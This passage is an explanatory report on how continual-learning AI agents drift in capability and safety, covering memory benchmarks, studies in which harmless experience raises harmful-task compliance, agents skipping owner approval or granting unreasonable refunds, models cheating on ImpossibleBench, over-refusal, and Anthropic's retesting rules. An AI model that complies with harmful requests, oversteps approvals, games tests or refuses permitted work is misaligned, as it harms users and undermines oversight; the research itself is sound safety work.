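In the database sequence, the agent answers questions about Amazon product reviews without a description of how the database works. Asawa and colleagues deliberately organised the database awkwardly. For example, electronics prices are in cents, while other prices are in dollars. The agent can make up to 15 exploratory queries per question. For question 8, it has to count the verified purchases of electronics. An agent that remembers the right table and column needs one query, while an agent with no memory of earlier questions needs two or three more to find them.

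After question 20, a simulated migration changes parts of the database. A new column holds the current electronics prices, but the old column is still there. A saved note about the old column can now lead to a wrong answer.

Two or three experts reviewed each sequence to confirm that the work was realistic and that memory should help with it. The sequences are therefore useful for comparing ways of learning, but they can't show how often experience helps in ordinary work, because each had to offer something to learn.

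(Epoch AI's *CL-bench* describes a different benchmark with almost the same name, from Tencent and Fudan University. It tests whether a model can use new information in its prompt.)

### The formula for gain

Asawa and colleagues call the score on a problem its reward. The gain on problem $t$ is

$$g_t = r_t^{sf} - r_t^{sl}$$

where $r_t^{sf}$ is the reward with memory (stateful) and $r_t^{sl}$ is the reward without it (stateless). A hard problem lowers both, so its difficulty largely cancels out. Adding up the gains gives the total for a sequence. This is capability drift as defined at the start, measured on one problem at a time.

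The six sequences use different units, such as poker winnings and forecasting accuracy. To combine them, Asawa and colleagues divide the average gain by the most the system could have gained:

$$\hat{g} = \frac{\bar{r}^{sf} - \bar{r}^{sl}}{r_{max} - \bar{r}^{sl}}$$

Here $r_{max}$ is the highest possible average reward, or an estimate of it. For example, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.551 on the database questions with memory and 0.205 without, and the maximum was 1. Its normalised gain was therefore $0.346 / 0.795$, or about 44 per cent.

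Dividing the gain by the distance to a perfect score favours systems that start high. An improvement of 0.1 counts as 12.5 per cent of the possible gain for a system that starts at 0.2, and as 50 per cent for one that starts at 0.8. A tester who wants to know how much more an agent can do therefore also needs the raw scores.

### In-context learning against memory systems

The simplest system in the comparison uses in-context learning. The harness keeps the whole conversation in the prompt, so the model can see earlier problems and results while working on the next one. The dedicated memory systems store selected information instead. With Notepad, the model keeps structured notes. Mem0 automatically extracts memories and retrieves the ten most relevant, while ACE updates a playbook after each problem. Claude Code and Codex, which are general coding agents, continue one conversation and shorten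 it when it gets long.

The table shows results for the two models tested with several of these systems. Reward is the share of the gap closed between GPT-5.4's score without memory and the maximum score. The leaderboard figures come from Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* page in late November 2026.

| System | Model | Reward | Gain | Gain on leaderboard | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
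| In-context learning | Sonnet 4.6 | 22.3% | 25.4% | 24.1% | $30 |
| Claude Code | Sonnet 4.6 | 19.0% | 23.9% | 24.1% | $39 |
| Notepad | Sonnet 4.6 | 3.5% | 18.2% | 18.2% | $32 |
| In-context learning | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | 20.1% | 18.9% | $18 |
| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 15.1% | 20.2% | 22.4% | $18 |
| Codex | GPT-5.4 | 6.6% | 14.6% | 12.0% | $27 |
| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 4.6% | 8.6% | 7.7% | $63 |
| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 8.0% | 7.8% | 15.6% | $14 |

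Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain in-context learning did better than dedicated memory systems. It earned higher reward with both models, but on gain Mem0 tied with it in the paper and beat it on the leaderboard. Mem0 helped GPT-5.4 about as much as in-context learning did, but GPT-5.4 with Mem0 performed worse at the start.

In-context learning had the highest reward on only two of the six sequences, radio monitoring and patient survival. Claude Code did best on the database questions and poker, ACE on software repair, and Notepad on sales forecasting. In-context learning won overall because it did reasonably well on most sequences.

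The memory systems sometimes hurt performance. Sonnet 4.6 won about 317 big blinds (the larger of poker's two compulsory bets) over the 120 hands without memory, but only 115 with Notepad. In the survival sequence, one agent submitted identical estimates for 28 of 36 patient groups because the current study didn't measure the traits that defined them, even though the agent had seen relevant evidence in earlier studies.

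An agent can also overreact to its latest result. In the sales sequence, one agent decided it had forecast too many sales of a bed frame in New York, so it predicted flat sales of about 228 a year. After the next score, it decided this was too low and predicted growth of about 16 per cent a year, reaching 580, although the real sales pattern hadn't changed.

With in-context learning, an agent doesn't have to decide what to keep, but a conversation can't grow forever, and it ends with the session. The wholesaler's bookkeeping agent works across many sessions over months, so it would probably have to rely on notes or skills, even if it learned less from them.

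### Old models and a single baseline run

The leaderboard still listed the original twelve systems in November, none using a model newer than Claude Opus 4.7. Its averages differ from the paper's, but the costs and the radio-monitoring results are the same, so Snorkel AI probably changed how it combines the sequences rather than running them again.

Newer models may have much less to gain from memory. In Anthropic's experiment with the database task, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.655 without memory, while the best system in the original study scored 0.551 with it. If Anthropic used the same scoring, the new model does better with no experience than the best older system did after learning. Better models could also change the ranking of memory systems, since Anthropic found that some models use their notes much better than others.

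The gains are less certain than they look. Asawa and colleagues ran every system except Codex five times with memory, but the stateless baseline only once. In their results for each sequence, the margin of error for gain is the same as the margin for reward, so it doesn't account for random variation in the baseline.

In the radio monitoring task, every system scored about 19.8 out of 90 without memory, because a single scan reveals the same channels to all of them. With memory, GPT-5.4 reached 46.2 using in-context learning, while ACE barely improved the score.

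On software repair, differences in the baseline strongly affect the measured gains. GPT-5.4's baseline ranged from 8.1 to 10.0 out of 19, depending on the system around it. ACE had the highest reward with memory, 11.6, but gained only 1.6 because its baseline was also the highest. Mem0 scored 11.1 and gained 3.0, which may reflect more learning or an unlucky baseline run.

*Reliable Knowledge Acquisition for Continual Learning Agents* (2026) reduces this problem by averaging five stateless runs and comparing every learning method with that average, which makes the baseline steadier. However, if one method has a better harness, the harness's contribution will be counted as learning. A company testing its own agent would do better to run that same agent several times with its state wiped.

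A system can also have a high gain and still perform poorly. On patient survival, Notepad with Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gain of the twelve systems but the lowest reward. It started so badly that it was still worse than a simple average after learning.

### When average gain and the trend disagree

Average gain also doesn't show whether an agent is still improving. Suppose the wholesaler tests three copies of its bookkeeping agent on the same ten batches of invoices. One saves notes, one saves skills, and one has its state wiped before each batch. These invented scores are out of 100.

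| Batch | Wiped | With notes | Gain from notes | With skills | Gain from skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 40 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| 2 | 42 | 58 | 16 | 38 | −4 |
| 3 | 45 | 63 | 18 | 43 | −2 |
| 4 | 48 | 64 | 16 | 48 | 0 |
| 5 | 50 | 64 | 14 | 52 | 2 |
| 6 | 54 | 66 | 12 | 58 | 4 |
| 7 | 57 | 65 | 8 | 63 | 6 |
| 8 | 60 | 66 | 6 | 68 | 8 |
| 9 | 63 | 65 | 2 | 73 | 10 |
| 10 | 66 | 64 | −2 | 78 | 12 |
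| Average | 52.5 | 61.5 | 9.0 | 56.1 | 3.6 |

The notes have the higher average gain, 9.0 points against 3.6. To find the trend, the tester can fit a straight line to each column of gains. Its slope is

$$b = \frac{\sum_t (t - \bar{t})(g_t - \bar{g})}{\sum_t (t - \bar{t})^2}$$

The slope for the notes is $-101 / 82.5$, so the gain falls by about 1.2 points per batch. The slope for the skills is $138 / 82.5$, so the gain rises by about 1.7 points per batch. By batch 10, the copy with skills scores 14 points more than the copy with notes, although it ranks second by average gain.

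The scores with notes also rise over the ten batches, because the invoices get easier even as the notes go out of date. Without the wiped copy, the owner might conclude that the agent was learning throughout. A tester deciding whether the day 1 result still holds would care most about the last few batches. Real scores would be noisier, so the tester would need several runs before trusting either slope. The tester also shouldn't assume that a line fitted to ten batches will continue for a hundred.

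*TimeSage-EV* (Yao, Kong and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern with real agents. The agents analyse successive releases of public statistics, such as diesel prices and climate readings, over 24 periods. With the model Qwen-3.5-397B, an agent that kept its history did better than one that started afresh each time. With Gemma-4-31B, the history helped at first, but the advantage shrank and then became a disadvantage, which a test of only the first few periods would have missed.

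One of TimeSage-EV's agents can save small Python functions as skills, but a function only becomes available in the next period. A function saved while the agent analyses May's data can't affect the answer for May, so the tester knows the earliest period in which it could have changed a score.

The skills raised Gemma's overall score and cut its token use by 18 per cent. But the agent created and used most of the skills in the early periods, so it isn't clear that the library would keep helping for long.

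### Transfer and retention

An agent can improve at the tasks it is practising without getting better at anything else. Continual Learning Bench checks for this at the points where conditions change, such as after the database migration or when a new poker opponent sits down. Asawa and colleagues split the gain into two parts:

$$\hat{g} = \hat{g}_{\text{stab}} + \hat{g}_{\text{plas}}$$

The first part, stability, is measured on the first problem after each change, when the agent has only older experience to use. The second, plasticity, is measured on the remaining problems, when the agent has had some feedback on the new conditions. Notepad with Sonnet 4.6 had the most stability but was slower to adapt. GPT-5.4 with in-context learning had almost no stability, so nearly all its improvement came from repeated practice under the same conditions.

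The stability figure depends on very few problems, since the poker opponent changes only four times in 120 hands. It also mixes transfer, which is improvement on different tasks, with retention, which is keeping an earlier ability. The first hand against a new opponent tests transfer, while the return of an old opponent tests whether the agent remembers how that opponent plays.

Continual-ARC, the puzzle benchmark that Lorica's article draws on, brings back earlier problems by design, which tests whether an agent can find an old lesson as well as store it. The agent framework that often failed to load the right rule may have stored much more than it used, so a better search method might raise its score without any new lessons.

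*SkillEvolBench* (Lei, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tests transfer more directly by separating learning from the test. It has 30 groups of six tasks. The agent works on three tasks in each group, and a separate model call can write or revise a skill based on the record of the attempt and the test results. The researchers then freeze the skill library and give the agent the other three tasks. One buries the need for the skill in a broader request, another has a tempting shortcut that gives a wrong result, and the last requires several skills together.

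The agent can't save new lessons during the test because the library is frozen. Lei and colleagues also repeat the learning tasks with the frozen library, which shows whether the agent can now do the work it practised.

Scores on the two tests can move in opposite directions. With no skills, Claude Opus 4.6 passed 38.9 per cent of the learning tasks and 37.8 per cent of the new ones. With skills it had written from experience, it passed 48.9 per cent of the learning tasks when it repeated them, but only 32.2 per cent of the new ones. The drop is five tasks out of 90 and could be due to chance, but the improvement on repeated tasks clearly didn't carry over to new ones.

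SkillsBench left open whether models would write better skills after attempting a task. SkillEvolBench found that they often did not. Across ten models, skills revised only after failures lowered the pass rate on new tasks by an average of 2.6 percentage points, while skills updated after every learning task raised it by 0.4 points.

Summarised records of earlier attempts worked better than skills made from them. Agents that could retrieve these records passed 37.6 per cent of the new tasks on average, while agents with no saved experience passed about 34.7 per cent. This fits the results for in-context learning in Continual Learning Bench and suggests that models discard useful details when they turn experience into general advice. However, the difference between ways of saving experience was small compared with the 42-point gap between the easiest and hardest kinds of work.

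*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) measures a narrower kind of improvement. It has 600 levels, and an agent that fails one can revise its answer after feedback on what went wrong. A higher score on the second attempt shows that the agent can use a correction, but the agent might not do better on a different task.

### The order of the tasks

*ContinualSkillBench* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses longer sequences, with 100 tasks in each of five fields: healthcare, law, mathematics, finance and office work. Easier tasks come first, and the order is designed to let agents reuse earlier skills in later tasks. In finance, for example, an agent begins with basic calculations and ends with strategic decisions.

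Because the tasks get harder, an agent's score could fall even while it learns. Guan and colleagues therefore also run every task with no history or skills. Keeping experience helped in 14 of 15 combinations of model and field, and raised the average score by 16.9 per cent relative to these runs.

A customer might see a smaller gain in practice, because nearby tasks in these sequences share more skills than they would in a random order. A wholesaler's invoices, for example, arrive in whatever order suppliers send them. Asawa and colleagues partly reduce this ordering effect by shuffling the problems between runs where they can, though they still keep similar problems in blocks. A tester could estimate the effect by running the same tasks in several orders.

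Guan and colleagues also asked whether the skills themselves caused the gain. In three of the fields, agents that kept skills averaged 0.602, compared with 0.605 for agents that learned only from earlier context and feedback. The skills did help with some tasks that needed a repeatable procedure or a precise format.

Less capable models tended to build larger and more fragmented libraries. Over the 500 tasks, GPT-4o saved 384 skills, while the much stronger GPT-5.3-Codex saved 205. GPT-4o also reused its skills less often, and they received lower quality ratings. The comparison covers only three models, one of them from 2024, but the weaker model also kept far more files in Pokémon Red.

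### Longer jobs and dangerous abilities

The sequences in Continual Learning Bench contain 12 to 120 problems, and Asawa and colleagues acknowledge that real deployments can last longer. The bookkeeping agent might handle more than 120 invoices in its first week. After a year, it could have learned much more than these benchmarks can detect, or its notes could have become a burden, as Gemma's history did. Longer tests are possible but expensive. One run of Continual Learning Bench with ACE costs $63, and a reliable result needs several runs with memory and several without.

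Continual Learning Bench doesn't measure dangerous abilities directly, and neither do Continual-ARC, SkillEvolBench, ContinualSkillBench or TimeSage-EV. An agent that quickly learns to navigate an unfamiliar codebase might also learn to navigate a company's network. But a safety tester can't infer from a 25 per cent gain on Continual Learning Bench how much better the agent would get at breaking into one. A low gain isn't reassuring either, because it could simply be the result of playing poker badly.

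A tester could use the same design to measure an agent's hacking ability. The agent would attack a series of isolated practice networks that share some hidden weaknesses, once with memory and once with its state wiped before each network. The tester would then freeze the agent's memory and skills and test it on networks of a different kind. The wiped runs would roughly match the result of a test on release day, and the frozen test would show how far the agent had improved on that result.

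## Safety results that change with harmless experience

Experience can change both how well an agent works and which requests it refuses. A safety test usually gives a newly installed agent a set of harmful requests and counts how many it carries out. If that number rises as the agent learns, the test result goes out of date, even if the agent has been given only harmless tasks since the test.

### Learning only from harmless tasks

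*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language models whose weights stayed fixed. Each agent gathered experience from harmless tasks, then received harmful tasks that it did not learn from.

In the web environment, the agents learned on WebArena, which contains working websites such as an online shop and a forum. The researchers then tested them on BrowserART, a set of 100 harmful tasks for browser agents, and on 657 web cases from Agent-SafetyBench. In the other environment, a simulated home, the agents learned from 269 ordinary chores before receiving 269 hazardous instructions.

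The agents stored experience using one of two methods. Agent Workflow Memory extracts routines from a fixed set of finished tasks and adds nothing later. ReasoningBank writes short lessons from successes and failures and keeps adding to them as the agent works. The table shows the percentage of harmful tasks that agents carried out before and after they received experience through Agent Workflow Memory.

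| Model | BrowserART | Agent-SafetyBench (web) | Simulated home |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.0 → 50.0 | 56.9 → 63.6 | 21.2 → 29.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.0 → 23.0 | 34.6 → 37.7 | 30.1 → 39.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48.0 → 61.0 | 39.7 → 42.5 | 24.5 → 36.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39.0 → 53.0 | 45.9 → 51.1 | 25.3 → 28.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 62.0 → 76.0 | 51.8 → 54.2 | 20.1 → 27.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 62.0 → 73.0 | 56.2 → 58.1 | 20.4 → 29.0 |
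| Qwen3-8B | 65.0 → 77.0 | 56.6 → 58.4 | 15.6 → 21.2 |

Every model did worse on all three tests. Some individual changes are small enough to be chance (Claude's rise on BrowserART amounts to six tasks), but chance is unlikely to explain 21 changes in the same direction. The size of the effect depends heavily on the test. The rises are 6 to 14 percentage points on BrowserART and mostly below 4 on Agent-SafetyBench.

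With ReasoningBank, the harm rate rose early and then stayed high. In the longest run, Qwen3-32B kept learning for more than 800 steps, and its harm rate on Agent-SafetyBench rose from about 52 to just over 55 per cent. This increase was lasting but slow, and it gives little reason to expect an agent's safety to collapse if it runs for long enough.

*MemEvoBench* (2026) also found that safety doesn't always decline steadily. Agents whose memories already contained misleading material had average harm rates of 75.9, 75.2 and 80.1 per cent over three rounds. When users also gave biased feedback, the rate rose from 71.6 to 87.8 per cent. The feedback an agent receives may therefore affect its safety more than how long it has been working.

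### Lessons about how to act

Zhao and colleagues think the harm rate rises because stored experience mostly describes how to get things done and rarely when to stop. In one example, the household agent was told to light a candle and put it in a cupboard. Its memory contained lessons from harmless chores, including advice to activate important objects such as lights and to break a task into smaller steps. The agent decided both lessons were relevant and planned to put the lit candle in the cupboard.

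A longer prompt can affect a model's behaviour whatever the prompt contains, so the researchers ran a control in which they removed the lessons and lengthened the agent's ordinary instructions by the same amount. On BrowserART, GPT-4o carried out 37 per cent of harmful tasks at the start, 51 per cent with ReasoningBank's lessons and 38 per cent with the longer instructions. Across the five models tested in this way, the longer instructions never raised the BrowserART rate by more than three percentage points.

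This is good evidence that the content of the lessons caused the change. It doesn't show that the lessons had to come from experience, because a human-written manual of household chores might have the same effect. Loading more lessons at once also raised the harm rate, although each lesson was harmless.

In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues mixed in experience from 50 harmful tasks. When the agent had carried out those tasks, its harm rate kept rising. When it had refused them, the refusals prevented much of the rise, but the agent also completed noticeably fewer harmless tasks. In the simulated home, a mixture of refusals and completed harmful tasks gave results in between.

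The researchers interpret the lost work as needless refusal, but they measured how many harmless tasks the agent completed, and an agent can fail a task without refusing it. A tester could separate refusals from other failures by giving the agent harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones and counting how many it refuses. For the wholesaler, these might include genuine invoices from suppliers who have changed banks.

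### Memory, tools and workflow

In an earlier study, *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) looked at four routes by which an agent can become less safe: its model, memory, tools and workflow. Models that trained on tasks they had generated themselves became less safe, but the model route involves retraining, so it isn't capability drift. The experiments on the other three routes kept the weights fixed.

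In a test of memory, a coding agent running on Qwen3-Coder-480B spent three rounds fixing ordinary software bugs and summarising what had worked. The researchers also asked it to write harmful software. Without these summaries, the agent refused 99.4 per cent of the harmful requests and succeeded at 0.6 per cent. With the summaries in its prompt, it refused 54.4 per cent and succeeded at 20.6 per cent.

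A second memory experiment used 40 cases from customer service, sales, medicine and finance. In each case, the agent's memory contained past actions and their ratings, and a shortcut such as offering a refund had earned good ratings. Seven models took the unsafe shortcut in 71.8 per cent of cases on average, and never did so without the memories. Shao and colleagues wrote these histories by hand to make the shortcut attractive, so the figure doesn't estimate how often the problem would arise in ordinary use.

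They also ran a live version in which a simulated customer-service agent built its own memory over 100 rounds. Its results on ten test questions were stable until round 60, when they suddenly became much worse. Between rounds 50 and 60, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating for it. The test was small, but the agent's log supports the explanation that this refund caused the decline. Counting saved notes would not have helped predict the decline, because it came from a single event.

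To study tools, the researchers gave agents 25 pairs of similar tasks. The first task in each pair was harmless and gave the agent a reason to write a tool. The second involved a hidden security risk. Across eight models, agents handled the second task unsafely in 65.5 per cent of cases on average, ranging from 56 per cent with Gemini 2.5 Pro to 76 per cent with GPT-4o. Some failures came from a weakness in the tool, and others from the agent skipping a check when using a sound tool.

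Each pair targeted a known type of weakness, so the rate in ordinary work would probably be lower. The main results also lack a comparison with agents that write a new tool for the second task. If a new tool would have had the same weakness, saving the old one made no difference to the agent's safety.

Reusing a tool can cause harm when the new task has different privacy needs. In one example, an agent wrote a tool that removed names, phone numbers and similar details from customer records, and later used it on medical records. The code worked as before, but it left in ages and postcodes, which could help somebody identify the patients.

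The workflow experiment began with a single model call that answered programming questions. An automatic search for a workflow that scored better on ordinary programming tasks produced one that made three separate attempts and then combined them. Refusals of harmful requests fell from 36.3 to 5.6 per cent, and the harm rate rose from 54.4 to 83.1 per cent.

Choosing among three attempts might explain most of that fall. Suppose each attempt had a 36.3 per cent chance of refusing, the attempts were independent, and the last step always chose an answer over a refusal. The system would then refuse only when all three attempts did, which would happen $0.363^3$, or 4.8 per cent, of the time. Attempts at the same request won't be fully independent, so this is only a rough check. But it suggests that a system can refuse harmful requests much less often even if its model is just as likely to refuse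 them on each attempt.

Short warnings reduced the harm, but most of it remained. When Shao and colleagues told the coding agent to treat its memories as references and make its own decision, its harm rate fell from 20.6 to 13.1 per cent. A similar instruction at the last step of the workflow reduced that step's harm rate from 83.1 to 77.5 per cent.

### Unsafe successes that become skills

An agent can also learn from a harmful task and repeat the harm when nobody asks for it. Suppose somebody tells the bookkeeping agent to skip the owner's approval for one batch of invoices, and the agent saves that procedure as a skill. A month later, the owner asks it to process another batch. The request is harmless, but if the agent uses the saved skill, it will skip the approval again.

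*Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four agent harnesses (Claude Code, Codex, Hermes and OpenClaw) and six ways of learning skills. Each agent worked through nine harmful tasks and nine related harmless ones, in alternating groups of three. It then received three new harmless tasks in a fresh session, with only its skill library carried over.

An agent causes harm in the fresh session only if it writes an unsafe skill, loads it for a later task and follows it. The researchers recorded these steps separately. The agent wrote unsafe skills in all 21 combinations of harness and learning method, loaded them in the fresh session in 19, and caused harm there in 15. With one method on OpenClaw, the agent wrote very general unsafe skills but never loaded them. Its library would have looked alarming on inspection even though the fresh session was safe, and a better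 search method could have made the same skills dangerous.

Mao and colleagues report very different rates of harm for agents that had no harmful tasks to learn from. In an experiment that varied the number of harmful tasks, two of the combinations caused harm in 16.0 per cent of the final tasks when there were none to learn from. In a separate control that replaced each harmful task with a harmless one, the same two combinations averaged 4.0 per cent, and all 21 combinations averaged 1.5 per cent.

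The 16.0 per cent figure is hard to interpret. The standard sequence begins with harmful tasks, so an agent that stopped before the first one might have had no skills. Agents without skills caused almost no harm in the main experiment. The 1.5 per cent figure seems the better estimate, since it covers every combination and the agents had the usual number of chances to learn. The average with harmful tasks was 13.1 per cent.

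The final tasks in *Practice Makes Unsafe* were all harmless, while Zhao and colleagues tested their agents with harmful requests. This may explain why Zhao and colleagues found much larger effects than the 1.5 per cent in *Practice Makes Unsafe*. Harmless experience may make an agent more likely to obey a harmful request without often leading it to cause harm on its own.

The team also built a safeguard, SafeEvolve. When the agent writes a skill, one model call looks for unsafe passages and another deletes or narrows them. SafeEvolve also ranks risky skills lower when the agent searches the library, and retires skills that contribute to harm. A variant, SafeEvolve-UP, checks that a repaired skill still works on harmless tasks before replacing the original. The table shows OpenClaw's results in the fresh session, averaged over two learning methods.

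| Safeguard | Tasks with harm | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.3% | 53.3% |
| SafeEvolve | 4.0% | 40.7% |
| SafeEvolve-UP | 5.3% | 52.0% |
| SafeEvolve's process, judging usefulness only | 8.0% | 72.0% |
| SecureClaw, an existing rule-based tool | 4.7% | 60.0% |

SafeEvolve prevented most of the harm but reduced the agent's useful work by 12.7 percentage points. SafeEvolve-UP recovered nearly all of that loss. The version that judged only usefulness still prevented more than half of the harm, so part of the benefit may come from keeping a better library rather than from looking for danger. SecureClaw did about as well on safety as the two new safeguards, and its agents completed more work. The three had harm rates of 4.0, 4.7 and 5.3 per cent, or six, seven and eight harmful outcomes in 150 tasks, and these differences are too small to show which is safest.

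### Three causes of a worse safety score

Suppose the wholesaler's bookkeeping agent can now make payments, and a tester sends it a fake invoice with new bank details. It doesn't pay on day 1, but does on day 90. The agent may have become more capable, if it tried to pay on day 1 but filled in the form incorrectly. It may have become more inclined to act, if it asked the owner on day 1 but now pays because its notes are full of completed payments. Or it may be misapplying a rule. Perhaps the owner once confirmed a supplier's new bank details by phone, and the agent saved a note that new details need no check.

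The owner needs to know the cause to fix the problem. Correcting one note would help with the misplaced rule but would do little about a general tendency to finish every task.

To separate ability from the tendency to act, a tester can record attempts as well as successes. If $a$ is the share of harmful requests the agent attempts and $s$ is its success rate on those attempts, the harm rate is

$$h = a \times s$$

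In the workflow experiment by Shao and colleagues, the share of requests the system did not refuse rose from 63.7 to 94.4 per cent, while its success rate on those requests rose only from about 85 to 88 per cent. If the success rate had stayed at 85 per cent, the harm rate would still have reached nearly 81 per cent, so fewer refusals account for about 26 of the 29 points by which the harm rate rose. In the memory experiment, the agent originally refused almost everything, so fewer refusals must also explain most of the rise there.

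These calculations can be misleading because they count every request without a refusal as an attempt. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) found that GPT-6-Luna on its own explicitly refused 46.0 per cent of harmful chemistry requests and gave harmful answers to 2.7 per cent. Inside a harness called DrugAgent, it explicitly refused only 8.7 per cent, but it also gave harmful answers to fewer requests, 1.3 per cent. A tester therefore has to read the records and label real attempts. Giving the agent harmless tasks that need the same steps would also help, because better results on those would point to greater ability.

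Zhao and colleagues had human annotators choose one main cause for each case where experience had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. The cause closest to greater ability was "format recovery", where a lesson helped the agent produce a valid plan. Depending on the model, it accounted for up to 17 per cent of cases on BrowserART and 18 to 39 per cent in the simulated home. The other causes were general procedures for finishing tasks, which fit a greater tendency to act, and actions that were safe in the original task but dangerous in the new one, which fit a misplaced rule. These labels depend on judgement, and a single case could easily have more than one cause.

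*The Memory Trap* (2026) gives clearer examples of misplaced rules. After a user told an agent to skip confirmation during a routine clean-up, the agent also skipped it on high-stakes tasks. After a request to be kind, it approved incorrect work. Both instructions were reasonable when given, but the agents applied them beyond the situations they were meant for.

A tester can check whether a learned rule is too broad by running the agent on matched tasks inside and outside the situation where it learned the rule, first with the original note and then with one that states the rule's limits. If the narrower note prevents the harm and keeps the benefit, the original rule was probably too broad. If removing any single note makes little difference, but the harm rate rises with the number of notes loaded, a greater tendency to act is the more likely cause.

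Agents don't always correct an outdated rule when they see new evidence. Lin and colleagues let trading agents learn a pattern from three episodes and then reversed it for two more. None of the learning methods adapted reliably. Agents using SkillOpt, for example, adapted worse than the non-learning agent after one episode of the new pattern but better after two.

### Ruling out other explanations

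A simple comparison of an agent before and after deployment can mix the effects of experience with those of new software. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) tested models that can process images and found that tool use alone made them fail to refuse more often. Claude Opus 4.6's failure rate rose from 13.6 to 18.1 per cent with no stored experience.

A harness can also change safety in either direction. In the chemistry study, an automated attack got harmful answers from GPT-5.5 in 2 per cent of cases when the model ran alone and in 60 per cent when it ran inside a harness called CACTUS. With GPT-5.2, CACTUS lowered the rate from 56 to 36 per cent. The experienced agent and its stateless baseline therefore need to be tested with the same harness and tools.

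Lin and colleagues also propose testing an experienced agent with access to its stored material switched off. If the harm rate returns to its original level, the stored material is responsible. Switching off only the skills or only the notes would help identify which kind of material caused the change.

The test requests also need to stay the same. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) gave agents with and without memory identical streams of emails, and the agents with memory broke safety rules more often. Because the emails changed over time, the study also ran a fixed set of requests against snapshots of each agent's memory from different points in the stream.

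### After the agent starts learning again

A test can show that a repair works now without showing that it will last. Chen and colleagues conclude from their survey of 683 papers that evidence from testing agents after they resume learning "remains sparse". Most of the work they reviewed deals with keeping unsafe material out, controlling when the agent uses it, or limiting the immediate damage.

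One successful attack proves that an agent has a weakness. Proving that the weakness has been fixed is much harder, because a deleted lesson can survive in a copy, or the agent can learn it again.

SafeEvolve ran its checks while the agent was learning but used a fixed library for the final three tasks, so its results can't show whether the agent would later write the same unsafe skill again. A stronger test would remove an unsafe skill, let the agent learn from further ordinary work, and then repeat the original safety test with a fresh copy of the resulting library. How often to repeat this test depends on how quickly the agent's stored material changes.

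### From laboratory agents to deployed ones

The direction of these results probably applies to deployed agents more reliably than the percentages do. Many of the experiments used handwritten histories or tasks that targeted a known weakness, in order to make failures visible. Deployed agents may also have fewer permissions or need a person's approval before a risky action, and some systems load no stored advice when none of it fits the task.

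Other differences could make deployed agents less safe than these tests suggest. Zhao and colleagues studied single agents for a limited number of steps, while a company's agents might share a memory for years. Customers also praise agents for the wrong reasons, and MemEvoBench found that biased feedback made agents steadily worse.

Newer models may not solve the problem. *The Memory Trap* found that stronger versions of Claude Sonnet and Opus cheated more when they had memory. It tested them on ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks that an agent can pass only by cheating. The study used fairly short scenarios and tested mostly one family of models, so the result may not apply to other developers' models.

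A test that names a well-known product can also sound more realistic than it was. *Practice Makes Unsafe* ran the Claude Code and Codex harnesses on a model called MiniMax-M2.7, so its results don't show how often either product fails with its usual model. The wholesaler would learn more by sending the same fake invoices to a day 1 copy and a day 90 copy of its own agent, both connected to a dummy bank account.

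## What present rules count as a reason to test again

Testing a day 1 copy of an agent against a day 90 copy takes time and money, and many companies will do it only if a rule requires it. Most rules for advanced AI apply to models, so a new model is the obvious reason to test again. It is less clear whether the rules call for another test when an agent has grown only through its persistent state.

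Suppose that on 1 September a freight company starts using an agent to maintain its computers. A large AI developer supplies the model, and the company runs the agent. By 1 December the model's weights are unchanged, but the agent has saved 400 skills, gained 12 tools, and begun sharing a memory store with an outside IT contractor's agents. One tool scans networks for weaknesses, and dozens of skills deal with faulty access settings. The developer tested the model's hacking ability in August, but nobody has tested what the agent can do now.

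### Anthropic's intervals before 2026

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. The first version (Anthropic, 2023) defined a category of dangerous models that would need stricter safeguards. A model fell into this category if it already had certain abilities, or could gain them through further work costing less than 1 per cent of what its training cost. That work could include fine-tuning, tool use, prompt engineering and scaffolding (code around the model, much like a harness).

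The maintenance agent's 400 skills surely cost far less than 1 per cent of what it cost to train the model. If they make the system dangerous enough for the category, then under this definition the model already belonged there on release day, and the August test should have shown it. This is a sensible way to handle drift in principle, but testers in August would have had to guess which skills a freight company's agent would write by December.

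Anthropic also had to repeat its tests after three months of such improvements, until it extended the interval to six months in October 2024. Anthropic (2026) explains on its policy page that its latest evaluations had finished three days late and that the extra time had improved them. It also found that the three-month interval led teams to test more often but less thoroughly.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) has the clearest triggers. Anthropic would first check whether a new or existing model was "notably more capable" than the last one it had tested thoroughly. Either of two conditions was enough:

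- The model's performance on automated tests in risky areas had risen by the equivalent of four times the Effective Compute.
- Six months' worth of fine-tuning and other ways of drawing out the model's abilities had accumulated.

Effective Compute measures an improvement in performance by the extra training computation that would have produced it. A fourfold increase means a model performs as well as the old one would have with four times the training computation. Anthropic planned to track this during training, so skills that a customer's agent wrote later would not have affected the measurement.

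The six-month condition was cruder but more useful here. Anthropic used calendar time because it had no good way to measure how much these improvements helped, and it counted better prompting and agent scaffolding among them. It is unclear whether it would have counted a customer's skill library, but this mattered less because the condition depended on elapsed time. The maintenance agent would not have triggered a test on 1 December, but Anthropic would have had to test the model again by the following spring anyway, and it aimed to finish within about a month.

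That test might still have missed the change. Anthropic had to consider what a realistic attacker could add to the model, including scaffolding and expert prompts, and to forecast improvements before the next test. But nothing required it to test the model with the freight company's skills, so a test with Anthropic's own tools could have given the same result as in August.

### Risk Reports since version 3

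Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February and replaced these triggers with regular Risk Reports, which Anthropic has committed to publishing every three to six months. The policy also introduced a list of safety goals, which *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, distinguishes from firm commitments.

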